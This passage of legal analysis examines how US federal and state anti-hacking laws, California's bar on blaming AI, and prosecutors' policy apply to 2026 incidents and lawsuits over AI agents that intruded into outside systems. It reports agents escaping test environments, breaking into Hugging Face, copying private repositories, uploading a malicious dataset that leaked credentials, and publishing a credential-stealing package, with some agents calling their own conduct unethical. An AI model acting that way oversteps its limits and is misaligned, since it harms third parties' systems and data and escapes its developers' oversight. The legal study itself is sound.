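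The last design uses an open-weight model, which its developer publishes for anyone to download and run. Just Security's article on the espionage campaign points out that Anthropic could discover and stop it only because the hackers were using a model that Anthropic controlled. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see a hacker's requests or close his account. The public is therefore less protected, but the developer is legally safer because it neither enters anyone's computer nor knows about any particular crime. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then acting head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said that merely contributing code to an open-source project, without criminal intent, is not a crime. He was speaking about digital assets such as cryptocurrency, and a speech does not bind a court, but the principle would cover most open-weight releases. It would not cover somebody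 who trained a model to break into computers and marketed it to criminals for that purpose.

### Policies, warnings and monitoring

Developers usually forbid hacking in their terms, which is some evidence that they do not want their customers to hack, but only if they enforce the ban. Backpage had publication standards, but its staff helped advertisers get around them, and the company limited how many alerts it sent to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

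Monitoring is evidence of good faith, because a company that looks for hackers and closes their accounts can hardly be trying to help them. But the company also learns about crimes this way, and that knowledge can be used against it. If staff learn on Monday that an account is breaking into a hospital and leave it open until Friday because the customer pays well, a prosecutor can argue that they knowingly helped for four days. Staff who leave it open to find out which other hospitals are in danger are trying to stop the crime. Their messages to each other would probably show why they left it open.

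Just Security warns that developers who ignore mounting evidence of misuse, or suppress internal warnings, may face criminal liability for consciously disregarding a risk. But such recklessness is not enough for the CFAA's access offences or § 2(a), so ignored warnings would matter mainly as evidence that the developer had come to want the customer's business *because* of the hacking.

### What the customer still risks

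A customer who hacks deliberately risks prison, while one whose agent unexpectedly breaks in probably has a defence under the CFAA. A more ordinary risk for customers who send agents where they are not welcome is a claim for breach of contract. In *Amazon v. Perplexity* the court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. Ropes & Gray note that hiQ beat LinkedIn on the CFAA in the Ninth Circuit, but a judge then found that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ ended the case by accepting a permanent injunction and $500,000 in damages.

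Few website owners would find it worth suing a single shopper, since closing her account is cheaper. A business that sends thousands of agents to a competitor's site is a more likely defendant. Goldman worries that ordinary people could face legal claims if they do not check each site's rules before visiting. Agents increase this risk, because a customer who asks for the cheapest flight may not know which sites her agent has visited or what their terms are.

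## California's anti-hacking law and its bar on blaming the AI

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered in California, whose anti-hacking law is easier on claimants than the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in almost every respect. Section 502 of the state's Penal Code, also known as CDAFA, covers more kinds of contact with a computer, requires a less demanding mental state and sets no minimum loss. Since January 1, 2026, another California law has barred companies from defending civil cases by arguing that their AI acted on its own. A non-profit group has relied on both laws in a lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion.

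### Access and causing access

The CFAA does not define "access". Under section 502, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, to access a computer is to "gain entry to, instruct, cause input to, cause output from" or communicate with its resources. Read literally, this means an agent accesses a server just by sending it a message. The scan of about 9,000 machines by Anthropic's research model was probably not an offence under the CFAA, because scanning does not bypass any barrier. Under section 502, each probe was arguably access, though a claimant would still have to show that it was made without permission.

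The broadest offence, in paragraph (c)(7), applies to anyone who "knowingly and without permission accesses or causes to be accessed" a computer. The phrase "causes to be accessed" covers a person who brings about an intrusion without carrying it out. In California, the victim can sue such a person. Under federal law, prosecutors can charge them through 18 U.S.C. § 2(b), but private claimants probably cannot rely on that section.

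Subdivision (j) adds that a person who causes access across a border "by any means" is "deemed to have personally accessed" the computer in both places. The legislature may have written this mainly to settle which courts can hear a case, since the subdivision concerns bringing civil and criminal actions. Even so, OpenAI would struggle to persuade a California judge that nobody accessed Hugging Face's servers.

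Paragraph (c)(2) covers a person who knowingly accesses a computer and "without permission takes, copies, or makes use of any data". The words "without permission" apply to the taking, copying or use of the data, not to the access. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that someone with a valid login can commit this offence by misusing the data. In that case, a private investigator had paid a police officer to search confidential databases. The Supreme Court reversed the federal conviction of Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police sergeant, for much the same conduct. OpenAI could therefore gain little under this paragraph by arguing that it was a Hugging Face customer and merely exceeded its permission.

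Section 502 also forbids knowingly introducing a "computer contaminant", which includes viruses and other instructions designed to record or transmit information without its owner's permission. The contaminant need not do harm, whereas the nearest federal offence, (a)(5)(A), requires both damage and an intent to cause it. The package that Claude Mythos 5 published on PyPI fits the California definition well, because it collected credentials from the systems that ran it. But the provision applies only to someone who "introduces" a contaminant and does not mention causing its introduction, so a claimant would have to show that the developer introduced the contaminant, using the model as a tool.

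Paragraph (c)(6) covers anyone who knowingly "provides or assists in providing a means of accessing" a computer in violation of the section. If a developer kept a customer's account open after learning that the customer was using it to break into a hospital, the hospital could sue the developer under this paragraph. It would not need to persuade a court that the CFAA allows claims for aiding and abetting. A developer that knew only that some of its customers were probably hackers would have a much better defence.

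### The Ninth Circuit's reading of state law

When the Ninth Circuit rejected Amazon's section 502 claim in *Amazon v. Perplexity*, it reasoned that liability under California's law also depends on who was "accessing or causing the access", as McCarthy quotes it. This is a fair description of paragraph (c)(7), but it doesn't explain why Perplexity was not causing the access, since two people can cause the same event. A shopper who asks for paper towels causes the Assistant to visit Amazon, and Perplexity's servers arguably cause the visit too, by telling the browser where to click. California's definition of access includes causing input to a computer, which is close to what those servers did.

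The sentence would not help OpenAI much anyway. OpenAI's tests had no separate user, so if liability depends on who accessed Hugging Face's servers or caused the access, OpenAI is the only candidate.

California's courts also do not have to follow the Ninth Circuit on this point. The California Supreme Court has the last word on what California statutes mean, and federal courts hearing state-law claims must follow its decisions or, if there are none on the question, predict how it would rule. The Ninth Circuit's prediction binds federal trial courts in its territory until California's courts decide otherwise, but it is only persuasive in state court. The same claim could therefore succeed in state court and fail in federal court.

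A state judge would have good reason to interpret section 502 independently of the Ninth Circuit's reading of the CFAA, which that court supported with the rule of lenity. Section 4 of California's Penal Code rejects the traditional rule that courts must read criminal statutes strictly, and requires them to follow the "fair import" of the words. California courts still favour the defendant when two readings are almost equally convincing, so the difference is one of degree. But the legislature also began section 502 by declaring its intent to "expand the degree of protection" against unauthorised access, which makes a narrow reading harder to defend.

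### Knowledge instead of intent

All fourteen offences in section 502 require that the defendant act "knowingly", the word that Congress removed from the CFAA's main access offences in 1986 because it might catch too many people. A developer that is practically certain its agents will break into somebody's computer, but would prefer that they didn't, has knowledge even though it probably lacks the "conscious objective" that the US Senate wanted the CFAA to require. An engineer who strongly suspects that an agent is inside an outsider's server, and deliberately avoids checking, would also be more likely to be liable under section 502 than under the CFAA, assuming California's courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge in this setting.

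Neither situation describes OpenAI on the published facts. The earlier escapes show that its staff were aware of a risk, but not that they knew a break-in would happen.

Anthropic may face a greater risk of liability under section 502 than under the CFAA. Its staff knew that its models were breaking into computers, and their only mistake was about whose computers they were. Under the CFAA, that mistake is probably a defence if it was honest. California's standard jury instruction, the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 1812. Comprehensive Computer Data and Access Fraud Act* (2025), requires the claimant to prove that the defendant "knowingly" did the prohibited act and, separately, that the act was without the claimant's permission. A claimant could therefore argue that the defendant need not have known about the lack of permission.

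Anthropic could argue that the Penal Code defines "knowingly" as knowledge of the facts that bring an act within the law, and that the absence of permission is one of those facts. The Code also excuses people whose honest mistake of fact disproves criminal intent. The argument is strongest under (c)(7), where "knowingly" is right beside "without permission", and weaker under (c)(2), where "knowingly" comes before "accesses" and the lack of permission comes later. The victims would probably choose (c)(2), because Anthropic's models took credentials and data in several of the incidents.

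### What a victim can recover

Only the "owner or lessee" of the computer, network, program or data can sue under section 502, and only if they suffered damage or loss. Unlike federal law, section 502 has no $5,000 threshold. The owners of the fifteen systems that ran Mythos 5's package might each have lost too little to sue under federal law, but in California an owner who lost $600 could sue. So could someone who owned only the data, such as the Hugging Face user whose private file OpenAI's agents took.

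The statute also expressly covers the reasonable cost of checking whether an intruder changed anything. The three companies whose systems Gemini entered could therefore claim that cost even if they found nothing wrong, without having to argue about whether it came from a "technological" harm.

| Question | CFAA | Section 502 |
|---|---|---|
| What is access? | Undefined; courts describe it as entering a system or part of one | Includes entering, instructing and communicating with a computer |
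| Does causing access count? | In criminal cases, through a separate statute; doubtful in civil cases | Yes, under (c)(7) |
| What mental state must the claimant prove? | Usually intent as to the access | Knowledge |
| Is there an offence for malicious code? | Yes, if the defendant intended damage | Yes, for knowingly introducing it, even if it does no harm |
| Who may sue? | Anyone with damage or loss and one of five listed harms | An owner or lessee with damage or loss |
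| Is there a minimum loss? | Usually $5,000 | No |
| What is the time limit? | Two years from the act or discovery of the damage | Three years from the act or discovery of the damage, whichever is later |
| Can the court award legal fees? | The Act does not provide for them | Yes |
| Can it award punitive damages? | The Act does not provide for them | Yes, for wilful violations with oppression, fraud or malice |

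The chance to recover legal fees could matter to Hugging Face, whose chief executive gave limited legal resources as one reason for not suing. Hugging Face has until at least July 2029 to bring a claim under section 502, a year longer than under the CFAA.

OpenAI might invoke an exemption for acts "within the scope of lawful employment", which section 502 defines as acts reasonably necessary to a person's work assignment. An engineer who starts a security test is doing her job, but nobody's job required breaking into Hugging Face. The legislature is also very unlikely to have meant to let companies avoid the law by assigning hacking to their staff.

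The criminal penalties are mild for a large company. A first violation of (c)(7) that causes no injury is an infraction with a maximum fine of $1,000, and the maximum fine for taking data is $10,000. Forfeiture could be more serious, because section 502 applies it to "any software or data" that the defendant owns and uses in the offence. Those words, taken literally, could cover the model.

### The law against blaming the AI

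Assembly Bill 316 added section 1714.46 to California's Civil Code. The section, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, bars anyone sued over harm allegedly caused by AI they "developed, modified, or used" from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". An AI agent that breaks into a server plainly meets the definition of "artificial intelligence" given in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which covers machine-based systems that have some autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs affecting physical or virtual environments.

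The bill was not mainly about hacking. An analysis by the California Legislature (2025) lists its sponsors as the Children's Advocacy Institute and the Organization for Social Media Safety. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), the bill's author, Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, spoke of AI systems that had coaxed children into harming themselves. The Assembly passed the bill by 70 votes to 1.

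The first version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) contained the prohibition without exceptions. The state Senate amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defences and evidence remained available, according to a later analysis by the Legislature. The final text preserves "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", as well as evidence that someone else was partly at fault.

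| What the developer argues | Does section 1714.46 bar it? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to break in, so the company is not responsible | Yes |
| Nobody at the company knew that the agent would enter an outsider's computer | Disputed, but probably not |
| A contractor left the internet connection open | No |
| The victim's own carelessness contributed to the break-in | No |
| Nobody could have foreseen that the agent would find this flaw | No |
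| Something else caused the victim's losses | No |

The bar on blaming the AI applies only in civil cases, so a developer facing prosecution could still argue that its AI acted alone. It also cannot change the defences to a federal claim. If Hugging Face sued OpenAI under both the CFAA and section 502, OpenAI could blame its agents in defending the CFAA claim but not the section 502 claim.

### Whether the claimant must still prove knowledge

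In a section 502 case, OpenAI would say that none of its staff knew its agents were entering Hugging Face's servers. A claimant could object that this rewords the defence that section 1714.46 forbids, since the reason nobody knew is that the agents were acting on their own. If a company may defend itself by saying it didn't know what its AI was doing, section 1714.46 has very little effect in cases that depend on a mental state, and the companies that supervise their agents least would benefit most.

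The wording gives this argument some support. Lawyers normally use "affirmative defense" for a new fact that the defendant must prove and that defeats an otherwise good claim, such as self-defence or the expiry of a time limit. Causation and foreseeability do not normally qualify, because the claimant has to prove them in an ordinary negligence case. The legislature listed them as examples anyway, so it seems to have used "defense" loosely enough to include denying part of the claimant's case. It preserved disputes about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, but did not mention knowledge.

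The developer would answer that barring a defence does not prove the claim. Suppose a law barred dog owners from arguing in their defence that the dog acted on its own. A man who sued his neighbour for deliberately setting her dog on him would still have to prove that she did it.

Section 502 itself favours the developer in two ways. Victims can sue only over one of its fourteen offences, each of which includes the word "knowingly". Section 1714.46 does not apply to prosecutions, so on the claimant's reading the same offence would require knowledge in a criminal case but not in a civil one. Section 502 also provides that in civil cases a child's conduct "shall be imputed" to the parent or guardian who has control or custody. The legislature therefore knew how to make one party liable for another's conduct under this statute, but it included no such rule for AI.

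The bill's background also suggests that the bar does not change what a claimant must prove. The California Senate Judiciary Committee began its account of existing law with the general rule that people are responsible for injuries caused by their lack of ordinary care. On this reading, the bar still matters in a negligence case because it stops the company from treating the AI as the real wrongdoer.

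A claimant might try to avoid the problem by relying on what the agents knew. According to the complaint in the lawsuit against OpenAI, some agents described their conduct as "out of scope and unethical", and another called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". But the claimant would still need a rule that attributes a model's knowledge to the company. California's Civil Code says that "any person may be an agent", and a model is not a person. Section 1714.46 stops a company from blaming its AI, but it does not treat the AI as an employee whose knowledge counts as the company's.

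The developer has the better argument, though no court has decided the point. The law firm Baker Botts calls the new section's prohibition "narrow but targeted", while another firm, O'Melveny, writes that the law "ensures that defendants are held legally responsible" for harm caused by their AI. O'Melveny overstates the law's effect, because a claimant can defeat one defence and still lose for lack of evidence.

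Even on the developer's reading, the bar would prevent OpenAI from arguing in a section 502 case that its agents' decisions made them, rather than the company, responsible for the break-in. That would seriously weaken any claim that nobody accessed the servers. OpenAI could still present evidence that the agents acted without instructions, but only to explain why its staff did not know. A judge could tell the jury not to treat the agents' independence as an excuse.

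### The LASST suit

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York non-profit, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on September 29, 2026. LASST aims to use legal advocacy to make advances in science and technology safer, according to *Ben Rashkovich*, Tech Policy Press' profile of one of its lawyers. Constantin reports that CNBC said the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems.

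Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) describes in detail the complaint against OpenAI's operating company and the OpenAI Foundation. The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused access to them, took or used data without permission, and introduced a computer contaminant. These allegations correspond to paragraphs (c)(7), (c)(2) and (c)(8) respectively. The alleged contaminant is probably a malicious dataset that the agents uploaded, which caused Hugging Face's servers to disclose confidential information, including credentials for its production systems. OpenAI could argue that a dataset is not a set of "instructions", but a file that makes a server disclose confidential information functions much like a program.

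LASST has pleaded two theories of knowledge. According to Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, the complaint alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered Hugging Face's systems and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the entry "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". If a court refuses to treat the agents' knowledge as OpenAI's, LASST can still rely on what the employees or officers knew or deliberately ignored.

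The published evidence for the second theory is thin. LASST points to OpenAI's decisions to switch off its models' cybersecurity safeguards and give the models tasks they could not solve as intended. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports the allegation that OpenAI knew its agents "were running amok". But OpenAI could have known that its agents were misbehaving inside its own network without knowing that they would break into Hugging Face. Internal messages might show that it knew this too, and LASST could demand them if the case gets far enough.

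The complaint uses section 1714.46 to argue that OpenAI is responsible because it developed and deployed the AI. But doing so does not establish that OpenAI acted knowingly.

OpenAI says that the Hugging Face incident was serious but that the lawsuit is "completely without merit". The case had no reported ruling by early December 2026.

### Suing without being the victim

LASST did not own the computers or data at Hugging Face, so it cannot sue under section 502 directly. It sued instead under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. The word "unlawful" lets a claimant base a suit on a violation of almost any other law, including a criminal one, and ask a court to stop it. OpenAI would have a fairly weak objection that this evades section 502's rule that only an owner or lessee may sue. The California Supreme Court held in *Cel-Tech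 v. Los Angeles Cellular* (1999) that another statute blocks such a claim only if it actually bars the action or clearly permits the conduct. Section 502 does neither, and it describes its civil remedy as being "in addition to" any others.

Until 2004, anyone could bring an unfair competition claim in California on behalf of the public. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations and demanding settlements, so voters approved Proposition 64 that year to stop them. A private claimant must now have been injured and have "lost money or property" because of the unfair practice. OpenAI will probably argue first that the claimant does not meet this requirement, which is called standing.

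LASST says its staff set other projects aside and spent dozens of hours briefing regulators, civil society groups and the public about the intrusion. It held three briefings. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar theory in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), holding that staff time can count as lost money or property. The doctors' association in that case had spent at least 200 hours of staff time responding to an insurer's policy on referrals. But the organisation must have been pursuing a genuine mission before the dispute, the disputed practice must threaten that mission, and the time must not include work on the lawsuit.

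OpenAI has two good arguments against LASST on these conditions. It could say that briefing regulators about AI accidents is LASST's purpose, so the intrusion added to its work without displacing any. It could also say that a group of lawyers preparing to sue would have done much of the same research anyway. LASST can reply that the doctors' association was also doing its usual work when it advised its members, and that the hours went into briefings it would not otherwise have held. The dispute may depend on LASST's timesheets. If they show that staff dropped particular projects to prepare the briefings, LASST probably has enough to continue.

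LASST would have found it harder to establish standing to sue in federal court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot give itself standing by spending money to gather information and campaign against something it opposes. That rule comes from the federal Constitution's limits on federal courts, so it does not bind California courts.

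The same weakness could affect section 1714.46, which applies only when the AI allegedly caused "a harm to the plaintiff". The agents broke into Hugging Face, and LASST chose to spend time on the consequences. LASST can point out that the section requires only an allegation of harm, but a judge who thought LASST's losses were self-inflicted might refuse to apply the bar.

None of these problems would arise if Hugging Face sued. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, called the company "the obvious potential plaintiff" and said his group went ahead because Hugging Face was not acting, for "structural reasons".

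### The injunction LASST wants

Private claimants cannot recover damages under the Unfair Competition Law, and LASST has not asked for any. It wants its legal fees and a court order forbidding OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorization, directly or through its agents. To get the order, LASST would normally have to show that the violations are likely to happen again. To show this, its complaint lists other incidents, including a May attack on RubyGems, which distributes software packages for the Ruby programming language, and the intrusions into Australian government websites.

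Whitmer hopes an injunction would push OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models, but the order as drafted might not do that. It repeats the word "knowingly", so OpenAI could say it had obeyed if it did not know about the next break-in either. An order requiring particular precautions, such as watching every test in real time and stopping any agent that reaches the internet, would be easier to enforce.

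LASST also has a claim that does not depend on section 502. It argues that OpenAI's practice of leaving others to bear the consequences of its unsafe decisions is "unfair" even if it is not unlawful. California's courts have used several tests of unfairness, including one that weighs the harm a practice does against its usefulness. These tests generally don't require proof that the company acted knowingly, so a judge who found that OpenAI's staff knew nothing about the intrusion could still order the company to change its testing.

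## How other states' anti-hacking laws differ

The victims of the 2026 intrusions, and the servers the models entered, were not all in California, so other states' laws could matter too. These laws differ most on whether causing access to a computer is enough for liability, and on what the defendant must have known. The table compares New York, Texas, Florida, Virginia and New Jersey, and adds Missouri because its offence is unusually broad.

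| State | Main prohibited act | Is causing access enough? | Mental state | May victims sue? | Minimum loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York (Penal Law § 156.05) | Using or accessing a computer without authorization | Yes; the law covers causing a computer "to be used" | Knowledge of the act and of the lack of permission | The article gives them no right to | Not applicable |
| Texas (Penal Code § 33.02) | Accessing a computer without the owner's effective consent | Not mentioned | Knowledge, probably including knowledge that consent was missing | Yes | None |
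| Florida (§ 815.06) | Accessing a computer without authorization | Yes | Wilfulness, and knowledge that the access is unauthorised | Only a defendant who has been convicted | None |
| Virginia (Code § 18.2-152.4) | Copying, altering or disabling data or programs | Yes, for copying | Malice or intentional deception in criminal cases; malice not required in civil ones | Yes | None |
| New Jersey (§ 2A:38A-3, a civil law) | Accessing a computer, or taking or altering data, without authorization | Not mentioned | Purpose or knowledge as to the access | Yes, if damaged in business or property | None |
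| Missouri (§ 569.099) | Accessing a computer without authorization | Yes | Knowledge of the act; no reasonable grounds to believe it was authorised | Yes, the owner or lessee | None |

In the states that cover causing access, the reasoning in *Amazon v. Perplexity* that the user, not the software company, entered the computer does little to help a developer. The Texas and New Jersey laws mention only a person who "accesses" a computer. Texas also punishes anyone who causes an innocent "person" to commit a crime, but a model is not a person. A prosecutor there would therefore have to argue that the model was the developer's tool.

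Texas law is broader in other ways. It defines access to include "approaching" a computer, which might cover the scan of about 9,000 machines by Anthropic's research model. Consent is also not effective in Texas if someone uses it for a purpose other than the one the owner gave it for, whereas under federal law *Van Buren* protects people who misuse access they actually have. In Texas, OpenAI could not easily rely on its Hugging Face account to excuse what its agents did there, because attacking Hugging Face is outside the purpose for which it gives customers accounts.

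### Carelessness about access and about permission

None of the six states clearly punishes a person who was only reckless or negligent about whether a computer would be accessed. One clause of New Jersey's civil law comes close. It covers "reckless" altering or obtaining of data, but the access itself must still be purposeful or knowing. A developer that runs a badly isolated test is careless about the access, which neither this clause nor the federal offence of reckless damage covers.

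Some of these laws can apply to a person who is careless about whether he has *permission*. In Virginia, a person acts "without authority" if he "knows or reasonably should know" that he has no right to do what he is doing. Missouri's offence covers someone who knowingly accesses a computer "without reasonable grounds to believe" that he has authorization.

Anthropic's staff knew that its models were breaking into computers but say they believed the computers were practice machines. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), an honest belief is probably a defence even if it was unreasonable, but in Missouri the belief would apparently have to be reasonable. A Missouri jury could therefore ask why nobody had checked whether the test environments were connected to the internet. Anthropic could respond that it had hired a specialist company, Irregular, to build them.

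New York is at the other extreme, because its definition of "without authorization" requires that the person knew they lacked permission or had received actual notice of this. Prosecutors can rely on a presumption that lets a jury infer that access was unauthorised if someone knowingly used a program to get around a security measure. But this applies to a developer only if it used the program knowingly, and the staff of OpenAI and Anthropic say they did not know their models were attacking outsiders.

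The Texas statute does not specify whether the defendant must know that consent is missing. In *McQueen v. State* (1989), the state's highest criminal court considered a similar offence, driving someone else's vehicle without the owner's effective consent, and required proof that the driver knew he had no consent. A Texas court would probably read the computer offence the same way.

Massachusetts law covers anyone who knowingly enters a computer system without authorisation, and also anyone who gets in "by any means", learns that the access is unauthorised and "fails to terminate such access". The US Senate committee took the same view of accidental intruders in a 1986 report, but the report does not have the force of law. In Massachusetts, an engineer who found the company's agent on a stranger's server and let it continue could not easily use the defence that the original entry was an accident.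 OpenAI's staff would not have broken this rule if, as the company says, they learned of the Hugging Face intrusion only after it had ended.

### Hugging Face's claim in Virginia and Florida

Northern Virginia has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centres. Suppose some of the Hugging Face servers that OpenAI's agents entered were there, and Hugging Face sued under Virginia law.

Virginia's computer trespass offence normally requires malicious intent, or intentional deception by someone acting without authority. But its civil provision, § 18.2-152.12, lets a victim sue over the listed acts "regardless of whether such act is committed with malicious intent". Those acts include altering data and making an unauthorised copy of it. OpenAI's agents copied four private code repositories and modified a private repository, and OpenAI should have known that it had no right to do either.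 Read literally, the provision might not require Hugging Face to prove that anyone at OpenAI knew the agents were there.

OpenAI would reply that a claim without malice still requires a deliberate act. In the ordinary law of trespass, a woman who takes a stranger's coat because she thinks it is hers has interfered with it intentionally, but a woman who trips and falls on it has not. OpenAI could say that its own interference was accidental in the same way. It could also argue that if the claimant need not prove malice, she must prove intentional deception, which is the alternative to malice in the offence. Both arguments are good, and a court might well accept one of them. Still, Virginia law gives Hugging Face a plausible way around the intent requirement that would probably defeat its federal claim. Hugging Face also would not have to show a $5,000 loss, and Virginia expressly lets victims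 recover lost profits.

Florida's law would be less favourable to Hugging Face than federal law. Under § 815.06, Hugging Face could sue OpenAI only after a criminal conviction, and prosecutors would have to prove that OpenAI acted wilfully and knew the access was unauthorised. OpenAI might also invoke an exemption for "authorized security operations" of a business, though Hugging Face had not authorised any.

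Florida has a separate civil law for businesses, the Computer Abuse and Data Recovery Act of 2015, which does not depend on a conviction. But the defendant must have acted knowingly and "with intent to cause harm or loss". The CFAA's offence of obtaining information does not require intent to cause harm or loss. If an OpenAI engineer had watched the agents inside Hugging Face's servers and let them continue out of curiosity, Hugging Face would probably have a good federal claim. Its claim under the Florida law would probably fail, because the engineer did not intend to cause harm or loss.

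### Where an intrusion happens

An intrusion can involve several states. OpenAI is based in San Francisco and Hugging Face in New York, and a cloud company may keep the servers in a third state. Legislatures have mostly dealt with this by treating an intrusion as happening in several places. Florida and California treat a person who causes access from one jurisdiction to another as having accessed the computer in both. New York has a similar rule for a person who causes the use of a computer across a border. New Jersey's criminal law treats the offence as occurring at the location of the computer entered, the location of the computer used to enter it, and the place where the damage occurs.

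A victim's home state is not always one of these places. New York's rule depends on where the computers are, so Hugging Face's New York address alone probably would not bring the intrusion within the state's offence.

Federal prosecutors face limits too, because they must normally bring a case in a district where part of the criminal conduct took place. In *United States v. Auernheimer* (2014), the Third Circuit overturned Andrew Auernheimer's conviction because he was tried in the wrong district. His partner's script had collected AT&T customers' email addresses, and prosecutors tried him in New Jersey, where about 4,500 of the customers lived. But Auernheimer was in Arkansas, his partner was in California, and the servers were in Texas and Georgia. The court held that the victims' presence in New Jersey was not enough.

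A private claimant also needs a court with power over the defendant. The claimant can always sue a company in the state where it is incorporated or has its headquarters. In any other state, the claim must usually arise from something the company deliberately directed there. The Supreme Court held in *Walden v. Fiore* (2014) that harming someone who lives in the state is not enough by itself.

A server's location can provide the necessary connection to a state. In *MacDermid v. Deiter* (2012), an employee in Canada emailed her company's confidential files to her personal account. The Second Circuit allowed the company to sue her in Connecticut, where its servers were. But she knew the servers were there, whereas nobody at OpenAI is known to have chosen Hugging Face's servers or the state they were in. OpenAI could therefore argue that it did not direct anything at Virginia.

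Hugging Face could avoid this dispute by suing in California. It could also bring a claim under Virginia law there, but the judge would have to decide whether that law applied to an intrusion launched from California. A claim under California's anti-hacking law, which requires knowledge, would be simpler unless Hugging Face wanted to rely on Virginia's looser wording.

### Whether the CFAA displaces state law

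Federal law can displace, or pre-empt, state law if Congress says so or if the two conflict. The CFAA has no clause displacing state anti-hacking laws, and the Congress that expanded it in 1986 expected states to handle many computer crimes. State and federal prosecutors can charge the same intrusion separately. The Supreme Court confirmed in *Gamble v. United States* (2019) that this does not violate the constitutional rule against trying someone twice for the same offence.

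Congress excluded claims for the negligent design of software from the CFAA, but that exclusion does not stop a state from holding a developer liable for carelessness. It bars only actions brought "under this subsection", meaning the CFAA's own civil provision.

The Copyright Act is a more realistic obstacle, because it displaces state claims that are essentially about copying a protected work. In *Rosciszewski v. Arete Associates* (1993), the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and four other states, held that the Act displaced a claim under Virginia's computer-crime law for copying a program. Hugging Face's claim for its copied repositories could fail for the same reason, since source code is normally protected by copyright. A claim based on the agents' changes to its servers, or on their use of stolen credentials, would be less likely to fail on this ground.

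### What state attorneys general have done

On August 3, 2026, fifteen state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). Iowa led the group, which included Texas, Florida, Missouri and Alabama. They told OpenAI to preserve its records of the intrusion and of any earlier ones, and to protect whistleblowers from retaliation. They also asked it to stop tests that prompt models to pursue advanced hacking until it could show that it ran them "in a controlled and responsible way".

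The letter uses a term from anti-hacking law when it accuses OpenAI of letting a model gain "unauthorized access" to several networks. But the only laws it describes are "consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes", and it does not name an anti-hacking statute from any of the fifteen states.

Alabama went further on August 20 by issuing a subpoena, a legal demand for documents and answers. The Alabama Attorney General's *Subpoena Duces Tecum #26-0007* (2026) relies on the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI who raised a safety* reports that the subpoena cites no other statute and that none of its sixteen requests mentions Alabama consumers. OpenAI could use the missing reference to consumers to contest the subpoena's scope.

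Consumer protection law is useful to an attorney general who is still looking for facts, because it lets the office demand documents before charging anyone. It fits the intrusion less well, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers and did not sell the company anything. A consumer case would more naturally concern what OpenAI had told the public about safety.

Even so, the answers could help someone bring an anti-hacking case. Alabama asked how OpenAI discovered the intrusion, what losses anyone suffered, and whether its models had broken into other systems. It also asked for the name of every employee who had raised a safety concern about any model test. Those employees could testify about what the company knew, and the published case against OpenAI is weakest on that point.

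OpenAI had until September 14 to respond. A spokesperson said the company was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would give government authorities a technical report. Drecksler (2026), summarising a POLITICO article in a newsletter, wrote in September that more than a dozen states had joined Alabama's investigation. California, which had not signed the letter, sued OpenAI on November 16. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of deception and creating a public nuisance.

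Montana also signed the August letter, but the investigation it opened in November involves a different company and problem. According to 96.7 KISS FM's *Montana AG Knudsen Opens Multistate Probe Into Meta's Muse AI Over Privacy* (2026), the investigation concerns fears that Meta's Muse assistant reads people's emails and texts without permission. Meta had 30 days to answer the state's demand for information.

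## Whether prosecutors will charge, and the suits brought under other law

State attorneys general have publicly done more about the 2026 intrusions than federal prosecutors, although only federal prosecutors can bring criminal charges under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). Federal prosecutors may decline a case even when they think they could win it, and Justice Department policy further limits their choice. States and private claimants can also use laws that don't require proof of an intent to break in.

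### The Justice Department's charging policy

The Justice Department's charging policy dates from May 2022 and appears in the chapter *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* of the current Justice Manual, the department's rulebook for its lawyers. Prosecutors may charge someone with access "without authorization" only if nobody with the power to permit the access had permitted it under any circumstances, the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and a prosecution would serve the department's goals of promoting privacy and cybersecurity.

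The second condition largely settles, for federal prosecutors, the open question of whether a defendant can rely on an honest mistake about whose computer it was. Prosecutors who follow the policy would not bring such a case, even if a court might reject the defence. Anthropic says it did not know its models could reach anything beyond practice machines, so under the policy prosecutors could not charge the company without evidence that somebody there knew otherwise.

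Under the policy, evidence of this knowledge could include technology meant to keep people out, a message telling the defendant to stay out, or the defendant's own words. Such evidence works well against a human hacker, who sees the login page he bypasses, but when an agent bypasses one, it may be that no engineer has seen it. The agents' written admissions would prove OpenAI's knowledge only if a court attributed them to the company.

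A company faces a greater risk of prosecution if its agents visit websites that have banned them. Prosecutors may not charge people merely for breaking a public website's terms of service, but they treat permission as withdrawn once the owner has sent a clear written demand that the defendant received and understood. Amazon sent Perplexity such a demand, though after the Ninth Circuit's ruling a prosecutor in that circuit would still have to show that Perplexity, and not the shopper, accessed Amazon's computers. A similar letter from Hugging Face would end any argument that OpenAI's customer account gave it permission, but it would not prove that anyone at OpenAI knew about the next intrusion.

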